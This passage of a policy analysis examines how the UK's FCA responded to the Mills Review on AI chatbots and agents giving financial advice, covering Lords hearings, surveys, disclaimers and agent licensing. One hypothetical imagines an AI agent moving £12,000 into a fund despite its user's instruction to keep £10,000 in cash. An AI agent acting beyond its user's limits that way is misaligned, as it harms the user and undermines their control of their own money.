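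OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not immediately available for comment on 6 July, Seers reported. None appeared as a witness when peers discussed regulating them in July and September. Their published terms are the closest thing to a stated position. As of late 2025, OpenAI prohibited using its services to provide tailored advice that requires a licence unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. Anthropic treated investment advice as a high-risk use and required businesses providing it to consumers to involve a qualified person and disclose the use of AI. Google told users in its terms not to rely on its services for financial advice.

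These terms mostly govern what customers do with the tools. They don't guarantee that a chatbot will decline to recommend a fund, and GPT-5.2 often named particular funds in the study by Choukhmane and colleagues. OpenAI's rule also depends on when the law requires a licence. If the FCA is right that general-purpose chatbots don't give regulated advice, an answer about a pension needs no licence, and the rule may not apply to it.

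### Lawyers and the FCA's chair

Lawyers disagreed about how much had changed. In *The FCA has finally woken up to the AI revolution*, written the day after the Review was published, Omar Salem (2026) saw a significant shift in tone. The FCA had previously insisted that existing frameworks were sufficient, and he thought it had left City firms to work out how its Handbook applied to a new technology. He thought the Review went much further because it addressed how much AI should be able to do for people and what protection they should have.

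Other firms emphasised continuity. A&O Shearman told clients that the Senior Managers Regime and the Consumer Duty would remain unchanged, but it expected clarification of how they apply to autonomous AI. In September, Caws and Tham (2026) noted in *What the FCA's Mills review means for financial services* that the FCA was not proposing a standalone AI rulebook. Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* listed keeping the current approach as one of the FCA's three options.

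These readings can be reconciled. A bank's compliance staff mainly want to know whether the bank's duties will change, and Mills largely left them alone. An AI company would be more interested in whether those duties might one day apply to it, a possibility Mills raised. Matthew Gregory of Norton Rose Fulbright expected "a substantial new phase of work" from the FCA, while his colleague Jonathan Herbst saw no immediate crackdown. Law firms also have a financial interest, since clients pay them for help with new rules and with uncertainty about old ones.

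International Adviser reported that Ashley Alder, the FCA's chair, defended the existing approach as "principles-based" and "outcomes focussed", and said the Review's recommendations built on work the FCA was already doing, such as letting firms test AI with the regulator. The argument for principles is that they can cover products and technologies that rule-writers did not foresee. Charlotte Byrne of the consultancy Capco made the same point when she welcomed the absence of a new rulebook that might soon become outdated.

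The FCA has evidence that this can work. GAP insurance covers the shortfall when a written-off car is worth less than its owner paid or owes. The FCA's 2022 data showed that customers got back as little as 6% of premiums in claims, while up to 70% went on commission. The FCA used its existing fair-value requirements to press firms to change, and estimates that customers gain about £70 million a year, according to Sellers in *Don't expect a simpler insurance rulebook, FCA tells Lords*. Bailie, whose firm faces such pressure, credited two FCA speeches with lowering the interest people pay to spread the cost of insurance.

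But principles worked in those cases because the firms were authorised, so the FCA could demand their data and restrict their business if they ignored it. The FCA has much less power over OpenAI.

### What ministers said

In December 2025, well before the Review, Livermore told a peer on behalf of the government that many people lack the support they need for financial decisions and are increasingly turning to general-purpose language models.

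The government's wider AI policy only partly addressed the problem. On 4 June 2026 a minister told the Lords that the government favoured regulating most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament (2026). That seems to make the FCA the regulator for a question about a pension, but the principle gives it no power over a company outside its perimeter. The government also planned to bring AI chatbots under the Online Safety Act, a plan the FCA welcomed in April, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). The Act mainly covers illegal content and the protection of children, so it would probably not help someone who received an honest but mistaken answer about tax.

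The government gave the clearest response on 14 July, eight days after the Review, when it accepted the recommendations of an AI adoption plan for financial services. These included a recommendation that the government and the FCA review whether the regulatory perimeter needs to change for AI-generated guidance, according to MLex's *UK govt accepts call for regulators to clarify AI rules* (2026). The Chancellor had commissioned the plan from executives at Starling Bank and Lloyds Banking Group, which both compete for customers who might ask a chatbot where to put their savings.

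The plan went further than Mills, who had only asked the FCA to consider an inquiry. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *HMT publishes financial services AI adoption plan* (2026), the plan called for a "comprehensive review" of advice-like answers from general-purpose models, after which the FCA should work with the government on "a clear policy and regulatory response". That response could still leave the regulatory perimeter unchanged, so accepting the plan did not commit ministers to regulating the tools.

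### The Lords hearing of 2 September

The committee returned to the subject when David Geale, the FCA's executive director of consumers, payments and competition, gave evidence. One peer had found AI useful in understanding insurance. Geale agreed that it could help people work out what to ask, but confirmed that the FCA does not regulate the AI companies. "That is not within our perimeter," he said, according to Insurance Post.

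The peer then pointed out that ChatGPT was taking over some of the work of comparison websites, which the FCA regulates, and asked whether companies such as OpenAI should be regulated too. Geale answered that people can buy through a comparison website, which earns something from the sale, whereas "you can't execute through the AI". He accepted that this could change as AI agents develop, and said the FCA needed to monitor this very closely.

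His distinction fits insurance fairly well, because advising on insurance counts as a business only if someone pays for it. It fits investments less well, because a company can give regulated advice on a fund without handling the purchase. The distinction may not last long either. In research by the Payments Association, a trade body, 58% of UK online merchants believed that AI agents had already made purchases on their sites. Those merchants were mostly ordinary shops and could be mistaken, but an agent that can buy shoes would need little technical change to buy travel insurance.

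AI had told one peer whether a policy suited their needs and how it compared with others. Asked whether the FCA should monitor this, Geale replied that the perimeter was "a matter for parliament, not us", though the FCA can recommend a change to it. Peers also suggested that the FCA was underestimating how much people already rely on AI for financial decisions. Geale said consumers needed to understand the tools' limitations, and that the FCA could impose requirements only on regulated firms.

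He also described the FCA's powers over those firms, saying its recent work on insurance had included 41 compulsory demands for data and 26 agreements in which firms accepted restrictions on their business. On 10 September, eight days after the hearing, the FCA was still considering whether to review the perimeter (Hughes, 2026, *FCA weighs AI challenge as ChatGPT reshapes insurance distribution*). In October, the committee published its findings on home and travel insurance and told the FCA that it "must go further" (McGee, 2026, *House of Lords criticises the FCA, saying it ‘must go further’*).

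### Whether regulation would take away useful help

For people without an adviser, the case against regulation is that a cautious AI company might stop answering their questions. Salem made the positive part of this argument, writing that AI agents could help consumers who are overwhelmed, disengaged or poorly served. The comparison websites supplied some of the best evidence for it, probably unintentionally. Over 70% of home insurance customers renew with the same company, and Bailie cited Imperial College research finding that people who don't switch pay about 20% more.

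On that figure, the homeowner with the £340 renewal could pay about £283 elsewhere (£340 ÷ 1.2), saving £57. He gains if a chatbot persuades him to look around, even if it explains the policy imperfectly, but he may just renew if the company has programmed it to refuse.

The best reply is that people without an adviser are also the least likely to have someone to catch a mistake. If 100 people each saved £57 by switching, but two of them each had a £3,000 claim refused because the new policy excluded a risk they had mentioned, the £6,000 in losses would exceed the £5,700 saved. Comparison websites reduce this risk by asking questions before they quote, and MoneySuperMarket asks 61 for home insurance. These websites are free to use and operate under FCA rules, which have not stopped them from helping people who have no adviser.

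That reply is persuasive for insurance, where a regulated alternative is easy to find. It is weaker for someone deciding whether to start investing, because individual advice is expensive and few firms had shown early interest in targeted support. The objection is therefore strong against requiring full authorisation for every answer about money. It is much weaker against requiring a company to keep records and correct mistakes that affect many users, since neither duty gives the company much reason to stop its chatbot from answering.

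### Whether leaving the tools alone is unfair

Regulated firms can point to compliance work that AI companies don't have to do. Compare the Market reviews its insurers every month, requires each to confirm every year that its products comply with the Consumer Duty, and suspended three in the year to June 2026. Yet Bailie described his service as "non-advised", meaning it presents information and leaves the choice to the customer. A chatbot that replies "take the second policy" is recommending a product, which the comparison website does not do, and the chatbot has fewer obligations.

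The strongest answer is that the websites have those obligations partly because insurers pay them for each sale. Lord Vaux asked whether insurers could get a better ranking by paying higher fees, and Lord Sharkey asked how many customers read the page explaining how the site makes money. Bailie said fees did not affect the ranking, but could not say how many people read the page. An AI company that takes no commission doesn't have this conflict of interest, so it doesn't need the same rules. Some regulated firms also benefit from the arrangement they complain about. MoneySuperMarket, for example, has an app inside ChatGPT, where it can reach customers it might otherwise have to attract with advertising.

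This answer holds only while the tools earn nothing from the products they recommend. If OpenAI started earning something like the £42 that Compare the Market collects for each policy sold, it would be hard to justify giving OpenAI's customers less protection than Compare the Market's.

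## What the FCA has done since October 2026

The FCA did not say over the summer which of Mills's proposals it would adopt. PwC's *Transcript*, a client briefing, noted that the regulator had yet to confirm "which, if any" it would take forward. A partial answer came in October. By 5 December 2026 the FCA was addressing the perimeter question through its ordinary work, but it does not appear to have announced or formally rejected the inquiry that recommendation 1 called for.

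### The October speech

Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, gave the first substantive response in her speech *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (2026) at a Bloomberg event on 19 October. According to EconoTimes, she said the regulator was incorporating six of the seven recommendations into its current work. The law firm Latham & Watkins took the speech as confirmation that the FCA was acting on the Review (LawFuel, *Law & AI*, 2026).

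EconoTimes does not name the recommendation that was left out, so the FCA may have dropped the perimeter inquiry. It is more likely to have dropped recommendation 7, the free public service for money questions, because it had work in progress on most of the other subjects. Its AI Lab was already running, and it was starting to use AI agents in its own supervision. Rusu also announced a framework for agents that act for customers, which the FCA would develop with industry, other regulators and the leading AI companies, and wanted reports of major incidents to cover serious AI failures and near misses. There was no similar sign of work on the public service, which would need partners and money. But this is only a process of elimination, and the FCA could resolve the question by publishing a list of the recommendations it is pursuing.

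If this process of elimination is right, the FCA accepted recommendation 1 in some form. But Mills wanted a study with a defined scope and an end date, followed by a choice between issuing new guidance, changing the regulatory perimeter and keeping the current approach. The FCA may never make that choice if it absorbs the work into its normal business.

Rusu acknowledged that AI can widen access to financial tools but can also "blur the boundary between regulated and unregulated activity" (Grice, *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice*, 2026). Rusu proposed a modest remedy, saying that the FCA wanted to make the existing boundary clear and that "our answer is not simply to expand our remit" (Professional Adviser, *FCA: Boundary between regulated and unregulated AI financial advice becoming blurred*, 2026).

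The word "simply" leaves some room for a wider remit later. But three days afterwards, Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, told Professional Adviser that the regulator would not advocate legislative change on AI. Because legislation sets the perimeter, this seems to rule out the second of Mills's three outcomes before the FCA has published any findings. However, the interview was about AI in general, and the FCA's Board would decide on the recommendation.

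Ministers could also act without waiting for the FCA to ask. In July the government accepted a separate plan that called for ministers and the FCA to review whether the perimeter needs to change for AI-generated guidance. Unless either changes its position, the government will review a change that the FCA has said it will not advocate.

### New evidence on consumers

The speech drew on two surveys whose results are easy to confuse. Professional Adviser reported that Rusu said only 40% of people who use AI for advice know they have no recourse if something goes wrong, which is close to the result of the Yonder survey in April. Grice wrote that 40% of young investors mistakenly believe the FCA regulates chatbots. The FCA's figure for that belief is 44%, from a different survey carried out on 24 July.

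The July survey had 666 respondents, so the margin of error on the 44% is about four percentage points. The FCA also found that 56% of these investors trusted AI tools, while 47% trusted television and radio, 46% trusted the press and 29% trusted social media influencers. Two-thirds expected to rely on AI more over the following year.

This is useful for the first part of the inquiry Mills proposed, on how people use the tools. It suggests use will grow among younger investors, although people are not especially good at predicting their own habits. It does not measure whether anyone gained or lost money, which the FCA would most need to know before deciding whether to seek new duties for AI companies.

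### Asking AI companies for disclaimers

Rusu made one direct request to the companies behind general-purpose tools, asking for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" about the limits of the financial information and advice their models generate. The FCA set no deadline, and it cannot penalise an AI company outside its regulatory perimeter merely for ignoring the request.

Better disclaimers could still help a lot of people. In the Yonder survey, 41% of AI users believed they had a protection that does not apply, equivalent to about 4 million UK adults. If a clearer notice corrected that belief for half of them, about 2 million people would better understand the risk they were taking.

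The FCA could check whether the notices work by asking the same question again. With 900 AI users in each survey, a fall from 41% to about 36% would be large enough to distinguish from chance. It could also ask people to describe the warning in their own words, since users may learn to ignore a sentence that appears under every answer. The word "proportionate" presumably reflects this risk. Someone about to move a pension needs a paragraph about the Ombudsman much more than someone who asks what an ISA is.

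The wording of the notice also matters. Telling users "You cannot take a complaint about this answer to the Financial Ombudsman Service" corrects a mistaken belief. Telling them "Do not rely on this answer" could also help the company defend a negligence claim, leaving users better informed but with a weaker case. The FCA could avoid this by suggesting the wording itself.

### Guidance for firms already inside the perimeter

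On the day of the speech, the FCA also published *AI in financial services: good practice and areas for improvement*, a set of examples from its supervision and its AI Lab. According to LawFuel, the guidance focuses on the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. The poor practices Rusu described included tools with no defined need, tools that exclude vulnerable customers, and exaggerated claims about what a tool can do. One better practice was letting customers reach a person when a complaint is serious.

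The examples add no new requirements, but they may still help a bank's compliance department, because firms had found it hard to work out how general rules apply to new uses of AI. LawFuel also expects the FCA to examine firms' use of AI more closely, and advises firms to keep evidence that they meet the FCA's expectations.

This guidance responds more to the Treasury Committee, which had asked for practical guidance by the end of 2026, than to recommendation 1. Slaughter and May had already told clients to expect it when summarising the Review. The guidance also slightly widens the difference Mills described, because a bank now has more to check before it launches an assistant.

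### When an AI agent needs a licence

The FCA went further in November, when it turned from chatbots that answer questions to agents that act. On 30 October, it had issued a joint statement with the CMA, the data protection regulator and the communications regulator Ofcom, its fellow members of the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) sets out the four regulators' current work on personal AI agents and how existing law applies to them. The statement fits Mills's advice to work more closely with other regulators, but it did not give any of them new powers.

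On 24 November the FCA published its own expectations in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). It was already talking to companies that wanted to offer personal agents to UK consumers. *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (Stan, 2026) reports that some of those products would need authorisation at launch and others could need it later as they gained features.

An AI tool can need authorisation because of what it tells people, even if it never touches their money. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) lists financial advice and financial promotions among the activities that may need authorisation, along with payment services and credit broking. Stan draws the line where an agent stops giving information and starts acting, for example by moving money or arranging a loan, which is a good rule of thumb but can miss advice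 and promotions.

The example of the homeowner with the £340 renewal shows how new features might bring a product under regulation. A tool that explains his policy gives him information. If it recommends the £270 policy and collects £30 from the insurer, the company that owns it may be advising on insurance. Completing the application may amount to arranging the contract, and ordering the payment from his bank account may be a payment service. The company could add each feature in a routine software update without launching anything it considers a financial product. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) makes the related point that companies may have to repeat their legal assessment as a product changes.

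The same applies to connecting accounts. Albu's list includes "authorised information services", which probably means services that collect data from a customer's accounts and show it in one place. These already need the FCA's permission or registration. If OpenAI brought its account-linking feature to Britain, the company could face the question of whether it needs permission or registration too, although it might be able to use a data supplier that already has permission.

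### What the expectations require, and of whom

The FCA addressed three groups. The table separates what each group must do under existing law from what the FCA would like it to do.

| Group | What the FCA expects | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised firms | Understand how much autonomy an AI system has, control its risks, and prepare for customers who send agents | Existing rules bind the firm and its senior managers |
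| Technology providers whose products carry on a regulated activity | Identify the activity and obtain authorisation | Existing law requires it, unless an exemption or exclusion applies |
| Technology providers outside the perimeter | Give clear disclaimers, supported by operational safeguards | None in itself |
| Social media platforms launching agents | Make the same assessment as technology providers | The restriction on financial promotions already applies; otherwise it depends on what the agent does |

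Authorised firms have the most to do. They remain responsible for an AI system whether they build it or buy it, and Albu reports that they should be able to show how they would control its risks in real time and under stress. They must also consider agents that belong to other people. If an agent instructs a bank to move £12,000 into a share fund, the bank needs to know that it is dealing with software, what the customer has authorised, and how to help if the instruction turns out to be wrong. The FCA asked firms to consider whether to accept payments ordered by an agent at all, and what liabilities they would take on if they did.

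A bank could then be responsible for part of a decision made on an AI company's product. Suppose the 45-year-old with £20,000 in savings had told her agent to keep at least £10,000 in cash, but the agent sent £12,000 to a fund anyway. The bank could be held responsible for failing to check her limits, if it had a duty to check them, but it would be unfair to hold it responsible for the choice of fund, which it never saw. The framework Rusu promised on identity and delegated authority could give the bank a reliable record of her instructions, but the FCA has set no date for it.

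The FCA's bluntest message was that technology companies cannot avoid the need for authorisation by calling themselves technology providers, because Parliament sets the boundary of regulation. The FCA has powers to intervene when a company offers regulated services without permission, and said it would use them if necessary. It also conceded that the personal context a language model holds can make the legal questions harder.

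None of this creates a new duty for a company outside the perimeter. A chatbot that answers questions about pensions without carrying on a regulated activity may still do what it did before the FCA published the page. The general prohibition and the restriction on financial promotions already applied to its owner, and still do. But a company planning to launch an agent would now find it harder to claim that it had no warning.

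The November approach is also in tension with the FCA's position on chatbots. In March the regulator relied on what general-purpose tools are set up to do, whereas in November it told companies to examine what their agents actually do. If a chatbot recommends that a particular user sell one fund and buy another, that is more likely to count as regulated advice under the November test than under the March one. The two positions can be reconciled if the business test or the exclusion for overseas companies takes the chatbot outside the rules. The FCA would make the boundary much clearer by explaining which of these it relies on.

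### Help for companies, and advice for their customers

The FCA offered practical help alongside the warning. Its AI Lab supports firms developing and testing agents, and companies unsure of their position can use its pre-application service. It also plans an Agentic Policy Sprint, where firms, technology providers and policymakers would examine how agents could fit into UK finance. The FCA had not set a date for the sprint when it published its expectations.

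A sprint could answer some of the questions in recommendation 1, particularly about agents that take a customer from a first question to a purchase. It would be poorly suited to the rest, because the participants would mostly be companies with products to sell, and the problems debt advisers described to Mills came from chatbots that only answered questions.

Separate guidance for consumers describes ways to delegate authority to an agent. A person can approve each transaction or let the agent operate within preset limits. These options correspond roughly to levels 4 and 5 of Mills's autonomy spectrum. Business Quarter reports that the FCA also encourages people to find out what protection they would have if a transaction went wrong. This advice is sensible but difficult to follow, because many people are already unsure what protection they have with a chatbot, and it would be harder to work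 out for an agent that deals with a bank, a payment company and an insurer.

The FCA returned to the subject on 30 November, when it outlined good and poor practice for firms and said that agents need clear limits to protect consumers, according to *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026). A limit such as a spending cap would not have saved the homeowner from a policy that excludes flooding, so the limits would have to cover the quality of the product as well as its price.

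### More freedom for regulated advisers

On 2 December, the FCA also announced changes to its rules on financial advice in *Simpler rules set to give firms freedom to help people make decisions* (2026). The changes take effect on 2 June 2027 and make it easier for authorised firms to give narrower advice. The FCA expects them to give firms the confidence to help hundreds of thousands more people.

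Narrower advice deals with one decision instead of a person's whole finances. The woman with £20,000 in savings might ask only whether to invest £12,000 of it. The adviser would need to know whether she has emergency savings or expensive debts, when she will need the money and how much she could afford to lose, but might not need to review the pension from her first job or plan her inheritance tax. She would still get a recommendation meant for her, which targeted support cannot give.

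The saving could be large. To take an invented example, if an adviser charged £200 an hour, a full eight-hour review would cost £1,600, or 8% of her savings, while two hours on the single question would cost £400, or 2%. The example shows why advisers often turn away people with modest sums, and why a shorter process might bring some of them back.

An adviser who looks at only one decision may also miss something that would have changed the answer, such as the new roof she will have to pay for next year. A good process would reveal the roof expense by asking when she needs the money, but it might not reveal a problem she does not know she has, such as a pension invested in a way that no longer suits her age. Critics of full advice would reply that an imperfect answer to one question is better than the help she gets now, which may be none. That argument is persuasive if the firm makes the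 limits of its advice plain, and people make much the same argument for chatbots.

The new rules narrow the gap between firms and chatbots in one respect. From June, firms should have a practical option between making suggestions for a group of customers and carrying out a full review. They could lower the cost further by using AI to gather the facts and draft the recommendation, while remaining responsible for the result. Mills had suggested something similar for targeted support.

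Most of the gap would remain. A chatbot answers at any hour, often for free, and can discuss a pension and a credit card bill in the same conversation. Narrower advice still takes a firm time and exposes it to complaints, so the firm has to charge for it or recover the cost elsewhere. The effect also seems limited, because "hundreds of thousands" is between 2% and 10% of the 9 million people Mills estimates already ask AI financial questions, and the people firms reach may not be the ones who were using chatbots. Targeted support also started slowly, so firms may be slow to use these rules.

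Relaxing the rules for firms is a reasonable response to the complaint about competition, but it helps protect consumers only if they switch from the chatbot to the regulated service.

### The inquiry one month before the deadline

Mills wanted the perimeter review finished within six months of 6 July, by 6 January 2027. By 5 December, 152 of the 184 days had passed. The table compares the main parts of the recommendation with what the FCA had made public by then, though the FCA may have done more in private.

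| What Mills proposed | Public position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Study how people use AI for their finances | Partly done, through the April survey and a smaller one of young investors in July |
| Assess the risk of harm | Accounts from debt advisers and consumer groups, but apparently no estimate of how often people lose money |
| Assess market integrity and regulatory arbitrage | FCA officials accept that the boundary is blurring; apparently no published assessment |
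| Examine how the law and PERG apply | Activities identified for AI agents; apparently no detailed analysis of chatbots' answers |
| Talk to AI companies early | Under way with companies planning personal agents |
| Work with other regulators | Joint statement on 30 October |
| Choose between new guidance, a changed perimeter and the current approach | No choice announced, although officials have spoken against new legislation |

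The FCA has made most progress on agents, which is sensible because companies have not yet launched many products and can still change their plans. It has made less progress on chatbots that give recommendations, even though millions of people already use them and they are the main subject of recommendation 1. The FCA may see agents as the greater danger because an agent can act without asking first and lose someone's money. But its survey found that people were much more willing to receive suggestions from AI than to let it act alone, so for now more of the harm probably comes from chatbots' answers.

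The other public bodies had not filled the gap. The Treasury's November decision to designate five more critical suppliers concerned financial stability, not advice to consumers. The CMA had joined the October statement and could already act against unfair practices by an AI company, but doing so would not decide whether a chatbot's answer counts as regulated advice.

The FCA could still meet the deadline, since Mills asked for a conclusion by then and did not expect new rules to be in force. If the FCA decided to amend PERG, it could say so in January and consult on the wording afterwards. If it preferred the current approach, a short paper with its evidence and legal reasoning would be enough. It might also treat its October and November publications as the response and publish nothing more, which would leave AI companies and their users without an explanation of why an answer about a named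 fund is unregulated. Its next annual perimeter report would be a natural place for that explanation, but if the report appears in March, as the last one did, it will come about two months after Mills's deadline.
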